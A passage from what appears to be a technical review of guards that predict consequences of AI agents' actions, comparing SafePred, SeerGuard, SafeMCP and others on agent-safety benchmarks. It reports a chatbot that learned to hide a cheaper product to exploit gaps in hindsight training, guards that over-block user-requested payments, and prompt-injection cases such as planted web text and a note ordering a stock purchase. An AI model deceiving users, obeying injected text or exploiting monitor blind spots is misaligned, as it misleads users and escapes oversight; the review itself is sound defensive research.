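| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that judging advice by its simulated consequences can produce a better model than judging it immediately, at least where the consequences are simple and easy to check.

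The study is weaker evidence that prediction itself helps. Besides a prediction, the evaluator got new information from the simulated outcome, learning whether the product had the required feature, which the conversation alone could not establish. An evaluator who gave immediate feedback but could see the product details might have caught the same lies, but the study did not test this. A guard that predicts an outcome from the same input that a direct classifier reads gets no such extra information.

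A model can learn to exploit what a simulation leaves out. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two products had them, one at $950 and one at $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 dishwasher had them. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. Because the hindsight covered only the product the customer bought, training didn't penalize the chatbot for hiding the cheaper one. An agent trained against predicted outcomes could likewise shift its harm to outcomes that the predictions don't cover.

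No study seems to have compared the two estimates as penalties in training an agent that uses tools. Related work varies other parts of the reward. *RUBAS* (2026) describes training that scores complete runs on safe tool use, safe arguments, safe responses and helpfulness. This training made agents safer while keeping them useful, but it scores what the agent did, not what a proposed action would lead to.

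*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares training an agent with rewards for the better of two runs and training it with a separate score for each run. The agent refused 87% of harmful tasks on AgentHarm when trained on paired comparisons, but 79% when trained on separate scores. The paper attributes the difference to timing, since a separate score can fail to distinguish an immediate refusal from one that comes after an unsafe action. Predicting outcomes might make this distinction easier to score. Testing that would require training the same agent twice, once with penalties based on predicted outcomes and once with penalties based on direct risk classification, and then measuring the harm its actions cause without relying on either the predictions or the classifications.

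## Comparisons of whole guard systems

Most published guards that simulate consequences combine prediction with safety rules, special training or advice to the agent, and their developers compare them with other complete systems. Three such guards from 2026 are SafePred, SeerGuard and SafeMCP. Each did better overall than most of its rivals in its developers' own tests, but it is hard to tell how much of the lead came from prediction.

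### From written rules to a revised plan

Chen and colleagues published SafePred in February 2026. In this system, a language model reads safety documents, extracts their rules and merges duplicates before the agent starts work. In the tests, the rules came from the papers that introduced each benchmark, so the guard had advance information about the kinds of behavior the benchmark would penalize. The researchers added one general rule, that every action must help with the user's task.

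For each proposed action, the guard then predicts the short-term and long-term effects, checks them against the rules and writes advice if it finds a violation, all in one prompt that includes the agent's reasoning. Hostile text on the screen counts as a violation only if the agent acts on it.

According to the paper, a fixed formula turns the list of broken rules into the risk score, but in the sample output the score is one of the fields the model writes. In all the printed cases, the score is 0.8 for an action the guard stopped, whether it broke one rule or two, and 0.0 for an action the guard allowed. With the threshold at 0.7, the score works as a yes-or-no label.

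After the guard stops an action, the agent uses the advice to revise the action and its plan, which can help even when nothing is dangerous. In one case, an agent trying to create a bookmark folder had repeated the same clicks for several steps. SafePred predicted that repeating them again would achieve nothing, scored the click at 0.8 and suggested opening the bookmark manager, which the agent then did. Such advice can raise the success rate without any improvement in risk estimation.

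In another case, which did involve a danger, an agent was about to run a script that needs an administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt. On SafePred's advice, the agent stopped and waited for the user.

### Compliance compared with a guard that does not predict

The main system compared with SafePred was HarmonyGuard, a guard for web agents with the same lead author. *HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads the agent's current and previous reasoning steps and checks whether the agent is breaking a rule and whether it is drifting from its task. If either is true, the model writes advice. HarmonyGuard also stores past violations as examples for later checks. Like SafePred, it has rules, feedback and a check on progress, but it doesn't write a predicted outcome.

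Both guards used Qwen3-Max and supervised an agent based on GPT-4o. The tests used 100 tasks from OS-Harm, in which an agent operates a desktop computer, and the 84 tasks of WASP, in which text planted on websites is meant to redirect the agent.

| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
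| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules given to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred was best on every measure, but its lead in compliance is small in absolute terms. On OS-Harm, the agent broke the rules in one task with SafePred and in seven with HarmonyGuard. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. With a general safety prompt and no guard, the agent complied more often on OS-Harm than it did with HarmonyGuard, but finished fewer tasks.

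SafePred's lead over HarmonyGuard on WASP depends on which HarmonyGuard result one uses. WASP has four types of attack with 21 tasks each, and SafePred reached 82 compliant tasks out of 84. The rates that Chen and colleagues print for HarmonyGuard on the four types correspond to 76 compliant tasks in total, or 90.5% rather than 92.9%. The original *HarmonyGuard* paper reports 81, or 96.4%.

The two papers report the same compliance rates for the three conditions without a guard, so they probably used the same set-up. The original HarmonyGuard used an older Qwen model, which makes its better result more surprising. SafePred's lead in compliance on WASP is therefore between one and six tasks.

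SafePred's lead in tasks completed without breaking a rule is more robust. The agent completed 81 of the WASP tasks this way with SafePred. With HarmonyGuard, it completed 57 in the later paper and 66 in the original one. The lead could come from better foresight, better advice or the revised plan.

The amount of history may matter too. SafePred reads up to seven recent steps and HarmonyGuard reads two. With the whole run as input on another benchmark, HarmonyGuard's compliance hardly changed, but the share of tasks finished within the rules fell from 6.0% to 4.2%. HarmonyGuard reports that the guard was attributing earlier violations to the current step.

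SafePred also needs a strong model. Chen and colleagues tried six models in the guard on OS-Harm. With two models, compliance was 98% and 99%. With the other four, it was 92% to 94%, lower than with the general safety prompt, and the agent finished 19% to 24% of its tasks, about as many as with no guard. One of the four was an 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned on predictions from larger models. Those predictions came from OS-Harm itself, so the model's 94% may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

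### Estimating risk without giving advice

Chen and colleagues compared the guards as risk estimators by having each one label every step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. Because the runs were already recorded, the guards' advice could not improve the results.

| Guard | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% |
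| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% |

SafePred's lead on WASP is 4.7 points in compliance but only 1.1 points in accuracy. This suggests much of its benefit in live use comes from the feedback it gives the agent after a stop.

The paper doesn't report recall, but the two columns constrain it. SafePred raised more false alarms than gpt-oss-safeguard and still made fewer errors overall, so it must have caught more of the unsafe steps. The size of that difference depends on the share of steps that were unsafe, which must have been at least 16% for GuardAgent's error rate to be possible. If the share was 20%, recall was about 71% for SafePred, 68% for HarmonyGuard and 57% for gpt-oss-safeguard. If it was 50%, SafePred's recall was only about four points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard's.

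SafePred may therefore be a somewhat better detector than the direct classifiers, but it raises nearly twice as many false alarms as the best of them. The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, a different model with 20 billion parameters, changes the model as well as the method. SafePred is also mainly meant to catch delayed harm, while every attack in WASP has an immediate effect.

SafePred did much worse in a test by a competing team. The *DreamGuard* paper, from August 2026, compares SafePred with several direct guards on four benchmarks of agent runs. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe runs that the guard flagged, then the share of safe runs it flagged.

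| Guard | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | 37.0% / 44.4% | 33.5% / 5.1% | 37.5% / 1.2% | 14.7% / 30.8% |
| GuardAgent | 88.9% / 66.7% | 57.8% / 30.6% | 45.7% / 3.5% | 44.3% / 22.2% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 55.6% / 59.3% | 76.6% / 19.6% | 25.3% / 1.9% | 37.0% / 0.9% |
| PolicyGuard | 22.2% / 66.7% | 36.8% / 24.7% | 54.4% / 1.9% | 85.1% / 32.5% |

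GuardAgent, the weakest guard in SafePred's own labelling test, had a higher F1 than SafePred on all four benchmarks. SafePred also did worse than TS-Guard, which writes no forecast, in a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. SafePred stopped the harm in 20 of the unsafe cases and preserved the task in 35 of the harmless ones, while TS-Guard stopped the harm in 32 and preserved the task in 47.

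These results probably understate what SafePred can do. On SafetyDrift and ASSE-Security, it flagged a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing. But it raised compliance on WASP from 55% to 98%, which a guard that poor could hardly have done. SafePred was designed for screen-based tasks and depends on suitable written rules, and a rival team has little reason to tune it carefully. Other comparisons in which developers run a competitor's guard may understate that guard for the same reason, including SafePred's own test of GuardAgent.

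DreamGuard offers a cleaner test of prediction, although it does not strictly simulate consequences, because it predicts the next state of the run as a list of numbers rather than as text. In one ablation, the researchers scored the current state instead of the predicted one and kept the rest of the design. On ASSE-Security, recall barely changed, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. With its forecast, VANGUARD also interfered less with ordinary work, and it stopped more attacks.

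### Delayed harms

SafePred is designed mainly to catch actions that look reasonable now but cause trouble later. Chen and colleagues tested this on OS-Harm tasks with what they call long-term risk, such as those in which an action hides later problems or makes human review harder. They report that the agent finished 35.0% of these tasks with SafePred and 22.7% with no guard.

The 35.0% figure must be a mistake. The paper's appendix lists 44 long-term tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%. The figure matches the success rate on all 100 OS-Harm tasks, which suggests that someone copied the wrong row. The agent finished 35 of the 100 tasks overall and 42.9% (24) of the 56 short-term ones, so the correct figure for long-term tasks is 11 of 44, or 25.0%. With no guard, the agent finished 10 of the long-term tasks.

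In the paper's ablation on long-term tasks, the row for the full system contains the same error. The table below gives all results as numbers of tasks out of 44, using the corrected values for SafePred.

| Version | Followed the rules | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 41 | 10 |
| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| Full SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| SafePred without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
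| SafePred without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
| SafePred without advice on the action | 44 | 7 |
| SafePred without plan guidance | 41 | 9 |

The agent's results with and without the long-term prediction differ by one task, although the printed success rates (35.0% with it and 22.7% without it) suggest a larger drop. The agent completed three fewer tasks without the short-term prediction and four fewer without the advice, so the table does not support the idea that long-range foresight helped it finish these tasks.

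The evidence for foresight is a little stronger on safety. The agent broke the rules in three tasks without the long-term prediction and in none with it. A general safety prompt also prevented all three violations, but the agent then finished only one task. SafePred was the only version that broke no rules and finished at least as many tasks as the unguarded agent.

All of these differences are small enough to be noise. The 44 tasks are 22 tasks plus one variant of each, so their results are not 44 independent observations. No version removes both predictions while keeping the advice, so these comparisons don't show what prediction adds.

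The tasks may not require much foresight. They include sending API keys, which are passwords for software services, and sending a confidential spreadsheet. A direct classifier could recognize the danger from these actions themselves, even though the damage may come later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and rarely represent harm that is delayed or builds up over several steps.

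### Predicting the next phone screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate phones, where one tap can make a purchase or delete data. Before the agent starts, the guard classifies the user's instruction directly and refuses it if it is openly malicious. Then, for each proposed action, the guard looks at a screenshot, describes in words what the action will do, explains the risk and labels the action safe or unsafe. An "unsafe" label ends the task, and unlike SafePred, the guard gives the agent no advice on how to continue.

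The researchers chose text because generating an exact picture of the next screen takes a lot of computation and the picture contains mostly irrelevant detail. The verdict depends on effects such as whether a tap will send money, and usually not on where the buttons are.

They trained one model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, for both stages. The 148,000 training examples came from four sources:

- 59,000 ordinary text requests with safety labels
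- 33,000 phone screens with an action, a description of the next screen, a safety label and a reason
- 8,000 text descriptions of safe and risky phone actions
- 48,000 yes-or-no questions about what the next screen will show

The main test, MobileSafetyBench, has 150 high-risk tasks and 100 low-risk ones. Yu and colleagues summarize the results in a risk-cost score,

$$\text{RCS}_\alpha = \alpha H + (1 - \alpha) L,$$

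where $H$ is the share of high-risk tasks the agent completed, $L$ is the share of low-risk tasks it refused, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse the first error is than the second. They also report a safety-utility score, which combines refusals of high-risk tasks and completions of low-risk tasks in the same way. Because they print both scores for several weights, it is possible to recover the underlying rates. For Qwen3-VL without a guard, for example, the risk-cost score is 0.347 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.217 at $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives $H \approx 0.43$ and $L \approx 0$.

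| Agent and guard | High-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, no guard | 43% | 13% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, guarded by untrained Qwen3-VL | 14% | 62% | 29% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL, SeerGuard | 13% | 66% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1, no guard | 37% | 49% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, SeerGuard | 13% | 69% | 65% | 22% |
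| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no guard | 46% | 49% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeerGuard | 16% | 79% | 69% | 26% |

SeerGuard prevented most of the harmful completions with all three agents. But with the Qwen3-VL agent, the untrained base model prevented nearly as many when used as the guard in the same two-stage system. Training the guard mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, from 29% of low-risk tasks to 17%.

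Part of that improvement may not come from prediction. A separate check of the instructions for the 150 high-risk tasks found only 14 that were dangerous as worded. The untrained model flagged 30 instructions, of which 12 were dangerous, while the trained model flagged 11, of which 10 were dangerous.

SeerGuard greatly reduced the share of low-risk tasks that the two stronger agents completed. GPT-5.1 completed 92% alone and 65% with SeerGuard. The training labels may be partly responsible. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, but the label for tapping the checkout button is "unsafe". Another gives the same label to typing in a card number, although the user has asked to link a new card to a PayPal account. A guard that learns from such labels will stop actions because they have serious consequences, even when the user has requested those consequences. Better predictions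 would not correct this mistake, because the guard already predicts the payment correctly.

The MobileSafetyBench results also do not isolate the effect of prediction, because Yu and colleagues did not train the same model on the same safety labels without the predicted screens. The only alternative tested without a guard model was a prompt instructing the agent to reason about safety, which lowered the share of high-risk tasks completed from 43% to 39%.

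### Skill at prediction and skill at judging danger

A second benchmark, MobileRisk, shows more directly what the models learned from training. It contains 102 unsafe and 102 safe phone runs. The models read each complete run and judged whether it was unsafe. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Unsafe runs flagged (of 102) | Safe runs flagged (of 102) | Correct (of 204) | F1 |
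|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, untrained | 65 | 28 | 139 | 0.667 |
| MobileWorld, trained only to predict screens | 52 | 21 | 133 | 0.594 |
| SeerGuard's model | 81 | 41 | 142 | 0.723 |

MobileWorld started from the same base model and became slightly better than that model at answering questions about the next screen. Yet it caught 13 fewer unsafe runs and raised seven fewer false alarms, so its lower F1 partly reflects that it flagged fewer runs. It still made more errors overall, and there is no sign that learning to predict screens helped it recognize unsafe runs.

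SeerGuard's model caught 16 more unsafe runs than the untrained base model but wrongly flagged 13 more safe ones. It judged only three more runs correctly overall, so the training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to call a run unsafe. This raises F1, which does not count safe runs that are correctly passed. Yu and colleagues also report a second set of results for what they describe as the same training recipe, with an F1 of 0.711 and 138 correct runs, one fewer than the untrained base model.

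Their experiments with the training data suggest that general knowledge of harm matters. When they replaced the ordinary text requests with more phone data, F1 fell to 0.667, the same as with no training. But the new mix also had 22 safe examples for each unsafe one, compared with two in the standard recipe, and this imbalance could account for the drop.

MobileRisk has a serious limitation as a test of foresight. The models read complete runs, so they can see the screens that followed every action except the last. A guard in use has to judge each action before the screens that follow it appear.

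### Taking tools away before the agent can misuse them

SafeMCP, published in June 2026, uses prediction to limit what the agent can do next. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools, and runs on the server that provides the tools. When the agent calls a tool, the guard predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A state is safe if no available tool could lead from it to a catastrophic failure, critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but some tool could cause such a failure, and unsafe if the failure has happened or is unavoidable.

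If the predicted state is unsafe, the guard blocks the call and returns an error. If the state is critical, the guard allows the call but removes the dangerous tools from the list that the agent sees next. In one example, an agent creates an account for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The guard predicts that the result will include a private key, which gives control of the money, and removes the email tool so that the agent can't send the key. The agent can then continue with other parts of the task. But the user had asked the agent to email the key, so the guard also blocked something the user had asked for.

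Qwen3-8B is first trained on recorded runs to predict the next state and identify upcoming unsafe steps. It is then trained on 2,000 worked examples, split equally among the three classes. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for classifying the state correctly and choosing the right tools to remove.

The *SafeMCP* paper reports tests with several agents, and the next table gives results for GPT-4o. The ToolEmu columns show the share of the 144 cases that had no undetected risk and the share that had a useful result. The AgentHarm scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the harmful or harmless tasks the agent carried out.

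| Guard | ToolEmu: safe | ToolEmu: useful | AgentHarm: harmful tasks | AgentHarm: harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 41% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| AgentMonitor | 81% | 22% | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| RL-Guard | 89% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| SafeMCP | 99% | 22% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

SafeMCP achieved high safety on ToolEmu with little loss of useful work. On AgentHarm, Llama Guard and AgentMonitor prevented more of the harmful work than SafeMCP did, but they also stopped far more of the harmless work.

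The ToolEmu comparison is uneven, however. The researchers recorded the agent's runs without a guard and had most of the rivals label the recordings, while SafeMCP intervened in live runs. They argue that the rivals can only stop a run, so a recording shows the same result. But an agent can often try something else after a guard blocks its call, as with SafePred or auto mode, and the agents in the recordings had no chance to do so. RL-Guard did run live, but without the hints it normally gives the agent.

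SafeMCP had also been trained on simulated runs with the tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, so only the test instructions were new, not the kinds of tool. Training on the right kind of example can greatly improve a direct classifier too, as WebGuard showed for web actions, but the SafeMCP tests include no direct classifier trained on the same runs.

SafeMCP's results on Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark it was not trained for, are better evidence that its skill transfers. Its average safety score was 77.6%, compared with 42.8% for Llama Guard and 31.2% for no guard. The paper gives no measure of useful work for this test, so some of the gain could come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

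The paper's third benchmark, PowerSeeking Bench, contains 112 prompts that tempt an agent to acquire more access than it needs. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SafeMCP raised safety from 37% to 92% and utility from 17% to 35%. "Utility" here means following an approved procedure, such as reporting the obstacle or asking a person for permission. An agent that completes the user's request by improper means scores zero, so preventing violations can directly raise utility.

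The ablations remove stages of training, again with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Version | ToolEmu: safe | ToolEmu: useful | AgentHarm: harmful tasks | AgentHarm: harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 42% | 17% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Full SafeMCP | 98% | 15% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Without learning the environment | 80% | 12% | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 84% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.69 |

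When trained without the stage that teaches how the environment responds, the guard still achieved about four fifths of the fully trained guard's reduction in harmful work on AgentHarm and about two thirds of its gain in safety on ToolEmu. That stage also teaches the guard to name unsafe steps, so learning to predict accounts for only part of the remaining improvement. All the versions still write a prediction when they run.

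### What changes together with the prediction

On WASP, SafePred let an agent finish far more tasks safely than HarmonyGuard did. That is a good reason for a developer to prefer it for similar work, whichever part of it is responsible. The result is much weaker evidence that simulating consequences helps, because the two guards also differ in their prompts, in how much history they read and in the advice they give. Comparisons of SeerGuard and SafeMCP are also affected by training data, which both guards had and most of their rivals lacked.

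Separating these causes requires comparing at least four versions of the same guard: with both prediction and advice, with prediction alone, with advice alone, and with neither. All four would need the same model, rules, history and training labels, and the versions without prediction would need to write a similar amount of other reasoning. For SafePred, the most important missing version is the one with advice alone. HarmonyGuard is similar to that version, but its lower success could come from its different prompt.

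Such a test would also need more tasks. Researchers would need about 160 independent tasks per guard for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 93% and 99% compliance at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more than 5,000 per guard to detect a difference as small as SafePred's corrected gain on long-term tasks, from 22.7% to 25.0%. Running both guards on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can reduce these numbers. Even then, an average gain would not show that the guard had acted on its forecasts, since Zhao and colleagues found that reliable predictions can fail to shape decisions as intended.

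## How accurate the predicted outcomes are

Researchers can score a forecast without a guard by comparing it with what the environment did next. They have done this for phones, text games, software tools and office programs. Models predict routine changes fairly well, and much better after training on recorded examples. They do worst when the outcome depends on information missing from their input, such as the contents of a database.

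### Questions about the next phone screen

*MobileWorldBench* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) introduced Next-State-QA, a test in which a model sees a phone screen and an action, such as tapping a button, and answers yes-or-no questions about the next screen. The researchers took 500 transitions from recordings of people using Android phones, and GPT-4o wrote eight questions about each after seeing both screens. The researchers kept 1,787 questions after removing those that GPT-4o could not answer even with the next screen in view, those about irrelevant details such as the battery level, and those on which human reviewers disagreed with GPT-4o.

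Random guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 76% overstates how often a model knows the answer. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2A - 1$. The table applies this formula to scores from *MobileWorldBench* and from Yu and colleagues, who ran the same test on SeerGuard's model. Where the two papers report different scores, the table gives a range.

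| | Accuracy | Share of answers known, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2–84.4% | 66–69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1% | 58% |
| SeerGuard's model | 76.2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.7% | 45% |
| MobileWorld, trained only to predict screens | 71.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 67.3–70.2% | 35–40% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 32% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 0% |

People answer about one question in six incorrectly, probably because the current screen does not fully determine the next one. For example, nobody can tell which articles a news app will load. SeerGuard's model has only 8 billion parameters but comes closer to human accuracy than GPT-5.1 does. However, Yu and colleagues leave Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their comparison, and their 3.5-point lead over GPT-5.1 is not much larger than the 2.9-point difference between the two papers' scores for the same untrained model. Newer models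 may do better than any of these.

The format also makes the test easier than a guard's job, because a question such as "Will a payment confirmation appear?" already names the event that a guard must predict without that hint. In a second test, models described the next screen in their own words, and GPT-4o rated the descriptions from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at answering questions, came sixth of eight untrained models because it wrote long descriptions full of invented detail. However, the eight totals ranged only from 11.8 to 12.2 out of 15.

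All eight models scored lower for completeness (3.4 to 3.6) than for accuracy (4.0 to 4.1). For a guard, an omission can be worse than a false detail, since the omitted event may be the dangerous one. Some of the shortfall comes from how models describe screens, because even models that could see the next screen scored only 4.0 for completeness. The recordings show ordinary phone use, so both tests provide little evidence of how well models foresee accidents.

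### Text worlds, software tools and office programs

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues prompted language models to predict how an action would change the state of a text game. Li, Wang and colleagues report in *From Word to World* (2025) that this kind of prompting often gives limited accuracy, and that most early studies scored only single steps. In their own tests, newer models were mostly better simulators, and training on recorded interactions helped even small models far more than a few examples in the prompt did.

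The five test environments were household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), a mock online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's real response exactly.

| World model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no examples | 42.6% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
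| GPT-4-turbo, three examples | 62.6% | 50.1% | 11.7% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

StableToolBench matters most for guards because its calls resemble those of a working agent. No prompted model matched a single response exactly. Exact matching is a harsh standard for open-ended text, but the prompted models also scored only 6% to 14% on word-level F1, which measures overlap with the real wording, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. These figures measure wording, so they do not translate directly into a guard's recall.

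Part of the benefit of training is learning the wording of an environment's responses. GPT-5 matched 13% of SciWorld's responses with no examples and 49% with three.

The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on giving the world model a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as what is inside a closed drawer. A guard on a real computer has no such description. In the other two environments, the fine-tuned model had to infer the hidden facts, and it scored 71% on TextWorld and 79% on WebShop. The TextWorld figure is a low estimate because the scoring counts correct paraphrases as errors.

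*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this idea to general agents, with a world model trained in three stages on seven kinds of environment. The paper reports that the model simulates better than frontier models do. Its recall held up comparatively well when Zhao and colleagues asked it to forecast later risks directly.

*Computer-Using World Model* describes a system that predicts the effects of actions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. One model writes what an action will change, and another draws the resulting screen. GPT-5 wrote the training descriptions by comparing screens recorded before and after each action. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 rated the predicted text at 0.60 before training and 0.69 after.

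A more practical measure is how often an agent chooses the same next action after reading the predicted text as it does after seeing the real next screen. Training raised this agreement from 50% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 39% to 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the predicted text still led to a different action about half the time. Some of this disagreement may come from replacing a picture with text, which could change the agent's choice even if the text were perfect.

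Predicted pictures alone raised the task scores of all four agents in the study. Adding predicted text lowered all four scores from that level, and two fell below what the agents had scored with no world model. The paper suggests that the text and the picture sometimes contradicted each other, or that their separate errors added up.

### How predictions mislead a guard

A guard's forecasts can introduce six types of error. Most have a counterpart in direct classification, but a written forecast can make an error more specific and more convincing.

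| Error in the forecast | Effect on the risk estimate | Can direct classification go wrong in a similar way? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a harm | Lowers it | Yes, by overlooking the same danger |
| Invents a harm | Raises it | Yes, by reacting to alarming words or features |
| Guesses a hidden fact wrongly | Either | Yes, but a score can allow for several possibilities |
| Assumes that a call succeeds | Raises it for a harmful call, lowers it for a precaution | Yes |
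| Drifts over several steps | Either | No, because it writes no chain of predicted states |
| Absorbs hostile text | Either | Yes, if it reads the text |

A detailed forecast can still leave out the main consequence of a command. In the SafePred case about an administrator's password, the script was meant to make the user's home folder read-only. The forecast that Chen and colleagues print covers the keystrokes, the password prompt and a likely login failure, but it doesn't mention that programs will no longer be able to save files in that folder if the script works. SafePred flagged only the password and gave the agent's corrected action a risk score of 0.0. Letting the task continue may have been right, since the user had asked for the change.

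A world model can predict harms that the proposed action would not cause. When Chen and colleagues used open models without fine-tuning as SafePred's world model, the models often rated reasonable exploration as high-risk. The paper attributes this to their limited reasoning and poor knowledge of how software responds, but doesn't report how many false alarms there were. The password case may be another example. The keystrokes printed for the proposed action end with Enter, which runs the script, and typing "password" appears only in the forecast. If the printed action is complete, the guard stopped the agent for a step it had not yet proposed.

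A predicted outcome can be wrong when it depends on facts the model hasn't seen. The appendix of *SafeMCP* describes a user who asked an agent to email a door's access history to the property manager, Jason. When the agent searched the guest list for that name, the guard predicted two clearly distinct Jasons, rated the result safe and left all the tools available. The real list contained several similar records with ambiguous email addresses. The agent then tried to send the history to one of those addresses, but the guard had seen the real search results by then and blocked the email.

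In another of the paper's examples, an agent searched a guest list for someone called Emily. The guard predicted three possible matches, rated the state critical and removed the tool that grants access to the building. Nothing suggests that the guard had more information about the list in this example. The names in its forecast were guesses, and the useful part was that a first name may match several people. A direct classifier can represent this uncertainty with an intermediate score, while a forecast of two distinct Jasons gives the judging step a false reason for confidence.

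The mistake about Jason did no damage because a search changes nothing and the guard had another chance before the email. If the agent's first step had been irreversible, the real result would have arrived too late.

**Actions assumed to succeed.** In another SafePred case, a document contained planted instructions to send an email to an outside address. The agent, which was working in a word processor, proposed a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes to open Gmail, write the message and send it. The forecast was that the browser would open and the email would go out. It didn't account for a click missing or the page loading too slowly, in which case the agent might have typed the message into the wrong window.

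Blocking the action was still sensible, because even a failed attempt to send the email would have been a warning. Assuming that a step will succeed is more dangerous when the step is a precaution. If an agent backs up a database and then deletes the original, a forecast that assumes the backup worked will make the deletion look safe. A direct classifier can make the same assumption without stating it.

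Li, Wang and colleagues measured drift by letting an agent finish a task inside the world model and then replaying its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's normal success rate. With the fine-tuned Qwen as the world model, this ratio averaged between 0.91 and 0.96 in the household, science and adventure environments, but only 0.67 in the shopping environment, where Qwen could not reproduce the varied search results.

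The simulations erred in both directions. GPT-4o completed 17% of its tasks in the simulated shop and 29% in the real one, so the simulation underestimated its success rate. GPT-4-turbo completed 50% of its simulated science tasks but only 37% of the real ones. These figures measure task success, but a long forecast could overstate or understate danger in the same way.

Drift also depends on the agent. The ratio was often below 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, which acted differently from GPT-4o, the agent that produced the training data. This is a concern for guards because the actions they most need to judge correctly are often unusual.

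Yu and colleagues describe a hostile note on a phone that contained an instruction to buy 100 shares of NVIDIA. When the agent tried to open a stock-trading app, the untrained Qwen3-VL guard treated the note as the user's request and rated the action safe. SeerGuard's trained model identified the instruction as not coming from the user and stopped the agent. The untrained guard's mistake was about who had authorized the purchase, so a perfect forecast of the next screen would not have corrected it.

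SafePred's main failure also involves hostile text. According to Chen and colleagues, the model sometimes treats such text as a generic warning and fails to distinguish real danger from harmless context, despite the rule that only acting on the text counts as harmful. They attribute this to vague safety rules, which give the model no clear standard for what counts as harm, even when its forecast is right.

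Direct classification has an advantage when hostile text is present, because a developer can keep that text away from the classifier. Anthropic's auto mode leaves out tool outputs for this reason. A world model usually needs the screen or the latest output to predict what happens next, so hiding hostile text from it also hides information it needs to predict well.

### Training on real transitions

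Training on recorded actions and results has the strongest evidence of the remedies developers have tried. It raised the share of tool responses predicted exactly from zero to 49%. It also helped phone agents in tests by Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, who used Qwen3-VL-235B as the agent on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks.

| How the agent chose its actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No scoring of candidate actions | 46.9% |
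| Scored candidate actions directly | 49.1% |
| Scored results predicted by the untrained model | 50.8% |
| Scored results predicted by a trained 8-billion-parameter model | 54.3% |

The second and third rows nearly compare direct classification with consequence simulation, but the score measures progress, not danger. Untrained prediction added 1.7 points to direct scoring, and a trained world model added another 3.5. With Gemini as the agent, the trained world model raised success from 63.4% to 66.1%.

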